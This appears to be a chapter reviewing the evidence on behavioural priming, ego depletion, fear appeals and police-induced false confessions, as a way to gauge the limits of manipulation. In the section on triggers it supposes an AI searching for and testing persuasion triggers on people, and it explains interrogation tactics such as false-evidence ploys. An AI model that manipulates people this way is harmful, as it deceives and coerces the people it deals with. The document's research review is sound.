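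People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just read "nurse", and few psychologists doubt this kind of priming. Behavioural priming is the bolder claim that such reminders also change what people do, without their noticing the influence. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows gave students scrambled sentences to put in order. Half of the students got sentences containing words associated with old age. An observer secretly timed the students as they walked down the hallway afterwards, and those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

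Hundreds of similar studies followed. In one, people who had thought about professors did 13% better at a trivia quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans. In others, reminders of money made people less helpful and reminders of God made them more generous. If these effects were reliable, persuaders could change people's behavior with little need for arguments.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 Belgian students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words covered the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39. The difference was well within chance, and the students predicted to walk more slowly were slightly faster.

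In a second experiment, with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues told half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. When the experimenters expected slowness, the students who had read the words walked more slowly, taking 6.95 seconds compared with 6.52 for those who had not. When the experimenters expected speed, the sensors recorded no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches gave the students who had read the words faster times. The expectations had apparently affected both the students and the timing. This experiment was also small, so it deserves some of the same caution as the original.

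Bargh replied that his experimenters had not known which students had read which words. He also said that the Belgian version used so many old-age words that students might have noticed the theme, and that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen's team had in fact asked 80 people which words they associated with old age, and used the most common answers to replace words that didn't translate well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in a bestseller, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to settle the matter by running rigorous replications. They never did, and Bargh told a journalist, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

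#### What the evidence on walking speed supported in 2012

*Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 reanalysis by Replication Index, assesses what a careful reader could have concluded at the time of this dispute. It covers 12 studies with 15 tests of priming with old-age words. After correction for publication bias, the average *d* is 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.10 and 1.03, so the failed Belgian replication didn't conflict with the evidence as a whole.

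The original results look lucky in this light. Bargh's two studies had 30 participants each and found effects of 1.04 and 0.79. If the true effect was 0.42, a study of that size had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such studies had about a 4% chance of both being significant. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant, but their article was about a factor that could reverse the effect and didn't present these results as a failure to replicate. The corrected figure of 0.42 may still be too high, because several laboratories had unpublished failures that the reanalysis couldn't include.

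#### A favourable meta-analysis and 70 replications

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for behavioural priming in general. It pooled 862 results from 351 studies and found an average *d* of 0.37. An earlier meta-analysis, *On priming action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found about the same average from 352 results. Weingarten's team also calculated that it would take almost 47,000 missing null results to cancel their finding. That calculation doesn't allow for teams choosing which outcomes to report, which would let far fewer unpublished studies produce the same average.

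In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 published priming findings as exactly as possible. Twelve attempts succeeded, meaning they found a significant effect in the original direction, and all twelve came from teams that included an author of the original study. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded.

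| Studies counted | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Original findings, in Mac Giolla and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Replications by teams with an original author (18) | 0.40 |
| Replications by independent teams (52) | 0.002 |
| All results in Dai and colleagues | 0.37 |
| The same results after correction for publication bias | 0.03 to 0.29, depending on the method |
| Preregistered results only, in Dai and colleagues (13) | 0.02 |

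These figures look much like those in the example of the useless trick. Only three of the meta-analysis's 224 reports mention preregistration, so almost all of its studies come from researchers who had not committed to their analyses in advance. The independent replications were also much bigger than the originals. Half of all the replications had at least 126 participants, and a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.37 slightly more than half the time. If the meta-analysis were right about the effects that the independent teams tested, 52 such studies should have produced nearly 30 successes.

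Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that priming is real. Their corrected estimate falls to 0.03 if they assume that researchers strongly favoured significant results in the expected direction. They prefer to assume that researchers favoured significant results equally in either direction, which gives 0.27. That seems generous in a field where most researchers were trying to confirm a prediction, although journals did sometimes print reversals. Their conclusion gets better support from a method that gives significant results almost no weight, where the average is still 0.14. The published null results therefore lean slightly towards priming. Selection for significance alone wouldn't explain this, but choices among outcomes or small real effects in some of the studies could.

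Dai's team also object that people replicating a study can make choices that favour failure, and that failures have become easier to publish than successes. They consider 13 preregistered results too few to be decisive. Those results alone are indeed compatible with an effect as large as 0.24. The independent replications are much harder to dismiss, because their confidence interval runs only from about −0.03 to 0.03.

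Defenders of priming have also argued that the effects depend on details of the setting that nobody fully understands, so outsiders can easily spoil them. But if these details mattered, some of the independent teams should have got them right by accident, and results should have varied between teams. They varied no more than expected by chance. The twelve successes also show signs of publication bias. Eleven came from studies without preregistration, and half of the twelve had 60 participants or fewer. Authors may be better at running their own experiments, but more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the necessary skill would have to be very rare.

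The replications do not rule out all priming effects. The independent teams tested 35 findings and may have picked ones they already doubted. Even if the 35 were a random sample and every failure were genuine, as many as 8% of all published priming effects could still be real. Some effects may also be too small for these studies to detect.

Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of the favourable meta-analysis, adds that the meta-analysis's average is a poor guide to any particular method. The true effects seem to vary so much that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.2, going by the spread that Dai's team report. A persuader needs one method that works, and an average over primes about money, flags, religion and achievement doesn't identify one. Also, 84% of the results came from words or pictures that people could see, and most of the studies did not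 carefully question people afterwards about what they had noticed. Some of the remaining effect might therefore be ordinary influence by visible hints.

#### Priming outside the laboratory

Some of the boldest claims about priming come from workplaces. In one study, call-centre fundraisers collected almost 30% more money when shown a photograph of a woman winning a race. In *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Shanks and Vadillo (2021) examined a meta-analysis of eight such field results that had found an average *d* of 0.68. That would make a photograph on an instruction sheet twice as effective as openly setting people a goal, which has an average *d* of 0.34. After correcting the selection of studies, they found signs of publication bias and concluded that the evidence did not establish the effect. The earlier meta-analysts defend the effect in *An updated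 meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and say that an independent researcher found publication bias had made a negligible difference.

Research on reminders of money has a similar history. A meta-analysis of 246 experiments put their average effect at 0.31, but Shanks and Vadillo point out that 62% of the studies that weren't preregistered had positive results, compared with only 11% of those that were. A very large replication in many laboratories found no effect.

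### From known triggers to unknown ones

These failed replications are good evidence against the kind of hidden, easy-to-use triggers psychologists had proposed. Researchers had strong incentives to find such triggers and looked for decades, but the ones they reported mostly disappeared when independent teams tested them. Someone who argues that an AI could steer people with a few well-placed words can no longer cite priming as proof that humans already do this.

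The replication studies can't establish a ceiling on the effects of triggers that nobody has tried. Psychologists based the original triggers on everyday associations, such as old age with slowness, and gave everyone in a group the same words. Replicating those experiments doesn't test a message that an algorithm finds by searching millions of conversations or tailors to a single person.

An average near zero could also hide a trigger that works on a few people, as Bustin's team claimed for sensation seekers and Red Bull. Such claims need far more data than they usually get, and the Red Bull claim rests on 140 people. If a trigger works on half of a group and does nothing to the other half, showing that the halves differ takes about four times as many people as showing an effect of the same size in a whole group.

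An AI that searched for triggers would face the problem that misled the priming researchers. Suppose it tries 1,000 useless messages on 30 people each and compares each group with a control group of the same size. The best message will appear to have a *d* of about 0.8 through luck alone. The AI could catch this error by testing its best messages again on new people, which would cost it less than it would cost a researcher and carry less risk of embarrassment. The history of priming shows how easily a search can produce false triggers, but it gives little reason to think that a more careful search would find no real ones.

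### Ego depletion

Some manipulation works without a hidden trigger, by wearing people down until they stop resisting. Psychologists seemed to have found a laboratory version of this in ego depletion, the idea that self-control is a limited resource that runs down with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced it in 1998. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual test, which has two tasks. In the first, half of the participants have to control an impulse, for example by naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that needs self-control, and if ego depletion is real, the first half should do worse.

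If the theory of ego depletion were right, tiring people first should make them easier to persuade, since it takes effort to think of objections. Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann reported this effect in *Resistance to Persuasion as Self-Regulation* (2007). Their participants did a depleting or an easy task and then read a case for a policy they opposed. The depleted participants resisted it less, mainly when its arguments were poor, which would make depletion especially useful to manipulators. Edward Burkley reported in 2008 that depleted people were easier to persuade and that resisting a message left people with less self-control.

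The general ego-depletion effect once looked very solid. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* recounts a meta-analysis of 198 studies that found an average *d* of 0.62. At that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of the people who did the easy task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), who had worked on that meta-analysis, report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that a later team found small studies had inflated the average and the corrected effect was close to zero.

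Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a preregistered test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, published in 2016. The average *d* was 0.04 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Smaller studies had similar results. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* (Xu, Demos and colleagues, 2014) had reported no depletion in four studies that measured how long people could squeeze a handgrip or how well they named ink colours. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reported none in a preregistered study that used one of the most popular depleting tasks, in which people watch a video and try to ignore distractions.

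Defenders replied that the 23 laboratories had not depleted anyone. In the laboratories' first task, people picked out words according to rules about the letter *e*. Dang (2016) points out in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that people in Baumeister's version first got into the habit of crossing out every *e* and then had to break it. The 2016 version kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming step, so people may have had no impulse to control.

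Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on depletion with Baumeister, led a second large test that tried to meet such objections. In the study, published in 2021, 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures intended to demand real self-control. The average effect (*d*) was 0.06 and was not statistically significant. When the researchers included people their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and just significant. The effect also seemed larger among people who said the first task had tired them. Englert and Bertrams argue that even this test is evidence neither for nor against depletion.

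Another defence is that depletion affects only people who believe willpower is limited, which would make depletion a matter of expectation more than of a resource that runs out. The claim goes back to a 2010 study with 60 participants. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes that study's statistical evidence as shaky. In the 2021 test, beliefs about willpower made no clear difference.

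The defenders may be right that the large tests didn't tire people enough. But the 198 earlier studies mostly used similar short tasks, so if such tasks can't deplete anyone, those studies didn't demonstrate depletion either. The same problem affects the persuasion experiments. Neither large test measured whether people gave in to a message, so neither directly contradicts Wheeler's or Burkley's results, but the tests do remove the main reason to believe that depletion explains them. People who have just done a dull, fiddly task might let a poor argument pass because they are bored or distracted. Finding out whether they do so at all would take large preregistered experiments with real messages.

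Crossing out letters for a few minutes is also a very poor model of serious exhaustion. The woman with the heart medicine had gone two nights without sleep before she gave in to her brother. We can't estimate how that affects someone's judgment from an effect of 0.06 after a short task. Researchers have to study sleep loss and prolonged pressure directly, as they have done with police interrogation.

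## Meta-analyses of fear and other emotional appeals

A persuader can also appeal to people's emotions openly, without using hidden words or exhausting them. Researchers have mostly studied fear appeals, which try to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow a recommendation, such as to give up smoking or get vaccinated. Fear appeals have a modest average effect across hundreds of experiments, whereas priming mostly failed when independent teams tested it.

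*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. In each sample, one group received a fear appeal and the other a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). At that size, about 61% of people who received the fear appeal would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. If 30% of people would get vaccinated without a fear appeal, an effect of this size would raise the figure to about 41%.

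The averages for attitudes (0.23), intentions (0.31) and behaviour (0.27) were similar. But researchers often measured behaviour by asking people what they had done, and about four in five samples answered on the day they saw the message. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished, so publication bias may have raised the average, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of it. Evidence on what people actually do can be very limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies counted vaccinations, and in that study a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than one without the fear appeal.

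Fear appeals frighten people much more than they persuade them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by a *d* of 1.00 but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. One reason may be that fear doesn't lead to one particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who point out that a frightened person might sell their shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

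### Something to do about the danger

Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found an average of 0.43 for messages that recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, and 0.21 for those that recommended a habit, such as regular exercise. One experiment they included, by G. C. Chu in 1966, varied how effective the recommended remedy seemed. The effect of fear on behaviour was 0.36 when the remedy seemed weak, 0.52 when it seemed moderately good and 1.71 when it seemed very good.

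Researchers have long disagreed about what fear does without this reassurance. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people resist an alarming message, summarised in *Appeal to fear in health care*: they may stop paying attention, turn against whoever sent it, or play the danger down. Kim Witte and Mike Allen found signs of both persuasion and resistance in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which covered more than 100 articles. A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives correlations between the strength of a fear appeal and attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15), equivalent to a *d* of 0.22 to 0.30. The correlation with defensive reactions such as denial was 0.20.

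Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy. Each separately made messages more persuasive, and a strong threat with little reassurance still persuaded people more than a weak threat with little reassurance. They nevertheless advised health campaigns to use strong fear only with equally strong reassurance, because they worried about defensive reactions.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok argued in *Threatening communication* (2013) that most of the earlier research used flawed methods. They analysed the six experiments they found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). With Loes Kessels, they later concluded in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* that information about coping with a danger matters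 more than threatening information. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that health organisations also disagree, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

The critics' criteria are sensible, because messages from different studies may differ in more than whether they include an efficacy statement. But six experiments are few, and the two sides may not be measuring the same thing. A message without an efficacy statement doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Smokers already know that quitting would help, and Allen and Witte note that people who get no efficacy information rely on their experience and existing beliefs. So fear may work without an efficacy statement and still fail on people who think nothing will help them.

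Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average, but an individual appeal can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a trial by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened people's belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

### Whether more fear persuades more

Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear may have a maximum effective level, which would limit how much a manipulator could gain by making messages more frightening. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05).

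That would be a practical ceiling, but the evidence for it is weak. The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the strongest messages could be considerably better or worse than the moderate ones. The strongest messages also may not have frightened people more than the moderate ones did, and most studies didn't check. Experimenters also can't frighten people very much. A film about road accidents, for example, is much less frightening than a phone call from someone who claims to have kidnapped your daughter.

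### Fear, evidence and other choices

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) compared fear with many other choices persuaders can make. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message, for example with and without humour. Across the 30 choices, the better version typically had an advantage of only about *d* = 0.2. Both versions could still be very persuasive, because this figure measures only the difference between them.

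They also calculated prediction intervals. A confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies, but a prediction interval shows where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Here are some of their results, converted from correlations to *d*:

| Choice | Studies | Average *d* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.20 | −0.86 to 1.32 |
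| Humour or none | 58 | 0.24 | −0.63 to 1.15 |
| Identifiable victim or not | 41 | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Sexual content or none | 11 | 0.04 | −0.61 to 0.70 |
| High or low confidence that people can do what is recommended | 21 | 0.41 | −0.28 to 1.14 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.39 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |
| Confusing the listener before making the offer, or only making the offer | 14 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.74 |

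Better arguments and more evidence had about twice the average effect of a stronger threat. But the studies differed in their topics and audiences, so this comparison is only rough. For a more direct comparison, 16 studies tested statistics against stories, which often appeal to emotion. Statistics did slightly better (*d* = 0.09), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fear and argument can also work together. Tannenbaum and colleagues list eight pairs of results from experiments that varied both fear and the quality of the arguments, with about 300 people hearing strong arguments and 300 weak ones. On average, fear increased persuasion by about 0.5 when the arguments were strong and hardly at all when they were weak. If fear worked by suppressing people's judgement, it should have helped the weak arguments too. But the individual results vary so much that the difference could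 easily be due to chance.

Only two of the 30 choices had prediction intervals entirely above zero: giving more evidence, and a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe. In this trick, a seller might say that a pack of cards costs 300 pennies, then immediately add that this is $3 and a bargain. The odd wording distracts the buyer, much as the philosophical puzzle does in Kokotajlo's made-up example. This is manipulation, and it had the largest average effect of all 30. But the 14 studies of it had only 1,106 participants in total, about 79 each, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Persuading someone to buy a pack of cards is also very different from getting them to act against their interests.

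Pooled evidence on guilt and anger is harder to use. O'Keefe and Hoeken left out one meta-analysis of guilt appeals because it had fewer than ten results, and others on guilt and anger because they studied the effects of the emotion itself. Finding that people who already feel guilty agree to more favours doesn't show how well a message can make people feel guilty, or whether they will resent the attempt. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* cites a meta-analysis of advertising by Brown and colleagues, which found that emotional appeals affect what people think of a brand more than whether they intend to buy it.

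### Whether a fear appeal is manipulation

*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes fear as an adaptive response that prompts people to deal with risks. On the trickery account of manipulation, frightening people about a real danger is manipulative only if they end up more afraid than the danger warrants.

It can be hard to judge whether the fear caused by even a single sentence fits the facts. In one Dutch study, some women read that one in fourteen women will develop breast cancer. Others also read "You also run that risk!" The extra sentence adds no facts, but it may correct a woman who had assumed that the figure applied only to other people. If she instead concludes that she will probably get cancer, her fear no longer fits the facts.

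Fear appeal studies almost never check whether the fear is warranted. Fewer than a third of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis measured fear at all, and those measurements don't show how afraid people should have been. Most of the messages concerned real dangers, such as smoking, HIV and car accidents. The average effect of 0.29 can't be used to estimate the effect of manipulation, because it mixes accurate warnings with exaggerated ones and some of it comes from information in the message rather than from fear.

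People can also be less afraid than the facts warrant. In 1992 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found that people examined the alarming parts of frightening health messages critically but not the reassuring parts, especially if they were at risk themselves. This bias makes it harder to warn people honestly about a danger and easier to mislead them into ignoring it.

One experiment in the meta-analysis suggests how much more persuasive a fear appeal is when people can't check it against what they know. In 1974 Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug that didn't exist. The marijuana messages had almost no effect on people's intentions to use it (−0.05 among people who had never used it and −0.17 among users). For the invented drug, the effect was 1.66, based on only 194 people. With an effect that large, about 95% of those who received the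 message would score above the control group's average. Avoiding an unknown drug that someone describes as dangerous is reasonable, so this result is better evidence of the power of deception than of a flaw in how people handle fear.

### Choosing the right appeal for each person

A small average can hide large effects on a few people, and the prediction intervals give some idea of how much a persuader could gain by choosing well. If the true effects of a stronger threat follow a bell curve, it does worse than the weaker one in about a third of settings. A persuader who always knew which would work better could raise the average gain from 0.2 to a little over 0.3. With ten independent appeals that each varied as much as fear does, a persuader who always picked the best would gain about 1.0, far more than any of the 30 averages. The persuader would need to know which appeal to use but wouldn't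 need a new kind of message.

So far researchers have been poor at predicting where a choice will work best. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at whether characteristics of the audience or message could help, but even the most helpful one typically raised the average correlation by only 0.06, and the most helpful pair raised it by 0.07. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better on women. By their estimate, the effect on an all-female audience would be about 0.3 higher than on an all-male one, but topics such as breast cancer may explain some of that. A persuader also can't count on combining everything that works. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct tests of combined message features, and in related research on changing behaviour, combinations did better than single methods in some studies and no better or worse in others.

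Knowing more about the individual hasn't helped much either. Argyle et al. (2025) had an AI write political messages based on each person's traits and beliefs, and these changed attitudes, but not much more than a single generic message did. Traits and beliefs may be the wrong information, though. A persuader who could see how someone reacted to one appeal before choosing the next would have better evidence of what works on them.

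## False confessions: case records and laboratory studies

A police interrogator may want a suspect to confess to murder, which can mean decades in prison, whereas most fear appeals are meant to get people to do something good for them. Some suspects confess to crimes they didn't commit, and a few come to believe that they are guilty. These false confessions are the best-documented cases of people talked into acting against their own interests. Ordinary detectives with some training obtain them, but they don't rely on words alone. They also control the room and the suspect's rest, and they seem to the suspect to control the punishment.

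### Types of false confession

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman distinguished three types of false confession. People make voluntary ones without any police pressure, often to protect the real culprit. They make compliant ones knowing that they are innocent, to end the interrogation or to avoid something worse. Suspects make internalised ones when they have started to believe the accusation. In 1973, for example, 18-year-old Peter Reilly came home and found his mother fatally injured. Connecticut police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a lie-detector test. He began to doubt his own memory and signed a confession, but the case against him later collapsed.

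Voluntary confessions reveal little about persuasion because nobody talked the person into them. In a compliant confession, the person confesses without coming to believe they are guilty, while in an internalised confession they also come to believe it.

### How an interrogation changes the choice

Drizin and Leo (2004) write in *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* that the most widely accepted explanation of why suspects confess is that they choose whichever option looks best to them, and the interrogator changes how the options look. Detectives question the suspect alone, so no one else can contradict the police or give other advice. They accuse the suspect, interrupt every denial and attack any alibi, so that telling the truth seems pointless.

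Detectives may also lie about the evidence, which American law generally allows. They may invent an eyewitness, a fingerprint or a videotape. *False Confessions*, a 2025 research review, gives the example of showing suspects a murder weapon and telling them that their DNA is on it. An innocent person who doesn't know that police can lie may conclude that a conviction is certain.

Once the suspect has lost hope, the interrogator offers reasons to confess. The mildest are that the suspect will feel better or that the family will forgive them. A stronger one is that judges and juries go easier on people who show remorse. The interrogator may also suggest that the killing was an accident or self-defence, and the suspect then infers that the sentence will be light, although nobody has promised it. Psychologists call this kind of excuse minimisation. In the opposite tactic, maximisation, the interrogator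 exaggerates the evidence or the likely punishment.

Suppose an innocent man thinks at first that he has a 2% chance of conviction if he denies a killing, and that a conviction means 20 years in prison. His expected sentence is then 0.4 years if he denies it and 20 years if he confesses. After the police lie about fingerprints, he puts the chance of conviction at 90%, which raises his expected sentence for denial to 18 years. If the detective then leads him to think that an "accident" would mean only five years, confessing appears to spare him 13 years. His arithmetic is correct throughout, but the 90% and the five years are both false, and the police led him to believe them.

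Long questioning gives suspects a more immediate reason to confess, because they want to sleep or go home. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, a 2025 paper, describes the theory that interrogation also uses up a limited supply of self-control. The idea that self-control runs out this way, known as ego depletion, did badly in large replications. Even if it is wrong, tired suspects may reason poorly or stop caring about long-term consequences.

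Internalised confessions occur when a detective presents evidence so strong that the suspect can no longer trust their own memory, then offers an explanation for having forgotten the crime, such as a blackout. Drizin and Leo consider these less common than compliant confessions.

### Case records

Drizin and Leo collected 125 confessions that were made in American police interrogations and later proved false. They accepted a case only if the confession could not have been true, for example because DNA excluded the suspect, the suspect was in jail at the time, or the crime had never happened. In one case, three people in Alabama went to prison for killing a newborn, although the supposed mother had been sterilized.

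Murder cases made up 81% of Drizin and Leo's collection of false confessions. A third of the confessors whose age was known were under 18, and at least 22% of all confessors had an intellectual disability, but most were adults of normal intelligence. Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in only 44 cases. Those interrogations averaged 16.3 hours, with a median of 12, and 37 lasted more than six hours. By comparison, more than 90% of routine American interrogations last less than two hours.

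*The Assessment of Disputed Confessions*, which appears on the website of a company that trains interrogators, argues that these cases can't establish interrogation length as a risk factor. The company has an interest in the question, but the objection has merit. Detectives probably question guilty murder suspects for much longer than guilty shoplifters, so false confessions should be compared with true confessions to similar crimes. Some of the reported lengths come from newspapers, and lawyers sometimes count all time in custody as interrogation. The records show that many false confessions followed very long questioning, but they can't show how many of those suspects would have confessed within an hour.

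#### The Central Park case

On the evening of 19 April 1989, someone raped a woman who was jogging in New York's Central Park and beat her so badly that she lost nearly 80% of her blood. A large group of teenage boys had been attacking other people in the park that night. Police had already arrested some of them when two men found the woman shortly before 1 a.m. Detectives questioned those boys through the night and the next day, and brought in others whom the boys named.

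Five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to taking part in the rape, four of them on video and most with a parent present. Nobody had recorded the hours of questioning before the videos. The boys and their parents later said that detectives had slapped them, shouted at them, and told some of the boys that they were only witnesses and could go home if they confessed. The police denied coercion, but one detective admitted falsely telling 15-year-old Yusef Salaam that his fingerprints would be on the victim's shorts.

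Semen from the crime scene matched none of the boys, but juries convicted all five, and they received sentences of five to fifteen years. In 2002 Matias Reyes, a serial rapist already in prison, said he had attacked the woman alone. His DNA matched, and a court overturned the convictions.

A sixth boy, Steve Lopez, refused to admit any part in the rape, although the others had named him as a ringleader. Prosecutors never tried him for it, and he pleaded guilty only to one of the other assaults. Denial might also have been better for the five who confessed, but a boy who believed he was just a witness couldn't have known that.

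### How often innocent suspects confess

The US National Registry of Exonerations, which records people convicted and later cleared, listed more than 3,800 cases in April 2026. About 13% involved a false confession (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026, *European exonerations*), which is roughly 500 people. The registry's *2024 Annual Report* counts 22 such cases among that year's exonerations. The proportion is higher for homicide, at 23%, and higher again where DNA cleared the person. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 DNA exonerations, more than 100 of them with false confessions. Nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors said only the real culprit could know.

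Schneider and colleagues found false confessions in 51 of 144 European exonerations, or 35%. They warn that the founders of the European registry all specialise in false confessions, so they may have been more likely to hear of such cases.

None of these figures is the probability that an innocent suspect will confess. Suppose police interrogate 10,000 innocent people, 100 of them confess, and courts convict 50 of those 100. If courts also convict 335 of the people who didn't confess, 13% of the wrongful convictions will involve a confession. The share would be the same if 1,000 people confessed and courts convicted 50 of them, along with 335 of the others. Even a complete registry of wrongful convictions therefore couldn't show whether 1% or 10% of innocent suspects confess.

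The registries also miss many cases. In *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) point to suspects whom police release before trial, people whose cases get no further scrutiny because they plead guilty to a lesser charge, and people who confess to employers or the military. Some innocent confessors are presumably still in prison. Nobody counts the innocent people who are interrogated and never confess. The case records therefore show that interrogation can have an extreme effect on some people, but not how large its average effect is.

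### The crashing computer

Experimenters can solve this problem by accusing people they know to be innocent. In a 1996 study by Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, 79 students typed what another person read aloud, after being warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key and asked for a signed confession. The reader, who worked for the experimenters, read slowly to some students and quickly to others, and in half of the sessions claimed to have seen the student press the key.

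The share of students who signed the confession rose from 35% with slow reading and no witness to 100% with fast reading and a false witness. The experimenters then listened to what the students told a person in the waiting room who was also working for the experimenters. In the fast-reading, false-witness group, 65% said without qualification that they had caused the crash, and 35% made up details of how it had happened. Nobody in the slow-reading, no-witness group did either.

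The obvious criticism is that people can easily hit a key without noticing. A student who was typing fast, saw the computer crash and heard from an eyewitness had good reason to believe the accusation. The penalty was also only a phone call from the professor. In a later study by Robert Horselenberg and colleagues, confessing cost participants most of their payment, and 82% of the 34 still signed, so the low stakes don't fully explain the result.

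The ambiguity of the accident seems to matter more. People usually know whether they have broken a lamp, and when experimenters in one replication accused 55 students of breaking one, nobody confessed, even though some also heard a false eyewitness. If about half of the students heard the witness, the true confession rate in that group could still be as high as 10%, but that is far below the rates among people accused of pressing the ALT key.

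Age also affects how often people sign. When Allison Redlich and Gail Goodman used the same computer task with a faked printout as evidence, 78% of 12- and 13-year-olds signed, compared with 59% of young adults.

### Cheating and bluffs

Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) used an accusation that innocent people would find harder to believe by mistake. They had 330 students solve some problems with a partner and others alone. The partner worked for the experimenters. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help on a problem meant to be solved alone, and most students gave it. An experimenter then accused every student of sharing answers and asked them to sign a statement. The innocent students knew that they hadn't shared anything. Some students heard excuses such as "you probably didn't realise what a big deal it was", some heard an offer of leniency, and some heard both.

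| What the experimenter used | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% |
| Offer of leniency | 72% | 14% |
| Excuses | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

With both tactics, the confession rate nearly doubled among guilty students and rose sevenfold among innocent ones. Guilty students were about eight times as likely to confess as innocent students when neither tactic was used, but only twice as likely when both were. The tactics produced more confessions but made each one much weaker evidence of guilt.

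In a bluff, an interrogator says that evidence exists that may soon settle the matter, but doesn't say what it shows. Jennifer Perillo and Kassin (2011) tested this tactic in three experiments. In one, which used the crashing computer with 79 students, 27% signed a confession when the experimenter used no tactic, 79% when a false witness accused them, and 87% when the experimenter said that a record of their keystrokes would be available later. In another, which used the cheating task with 72 students, none of the innocent students confessed without a bluff, but half did when the experimenter mentioned a camera recording. Many who confessed after a bluff said they had expected the evidence to clear them, so signing seemed harmless. Their inference was sensible but rested on a false premise, and they seriously misjudged how hard it is to take a confession back.

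The groups in those two experiments averaged fewer than 20 people, and other studies have had less striking results. A similar bluff about camera footage had no effect in an experiment by Miko Wilford and Gary Wells. When Japanese police officers questioned 120 innocent men in a version of the cheating task, none confessed.

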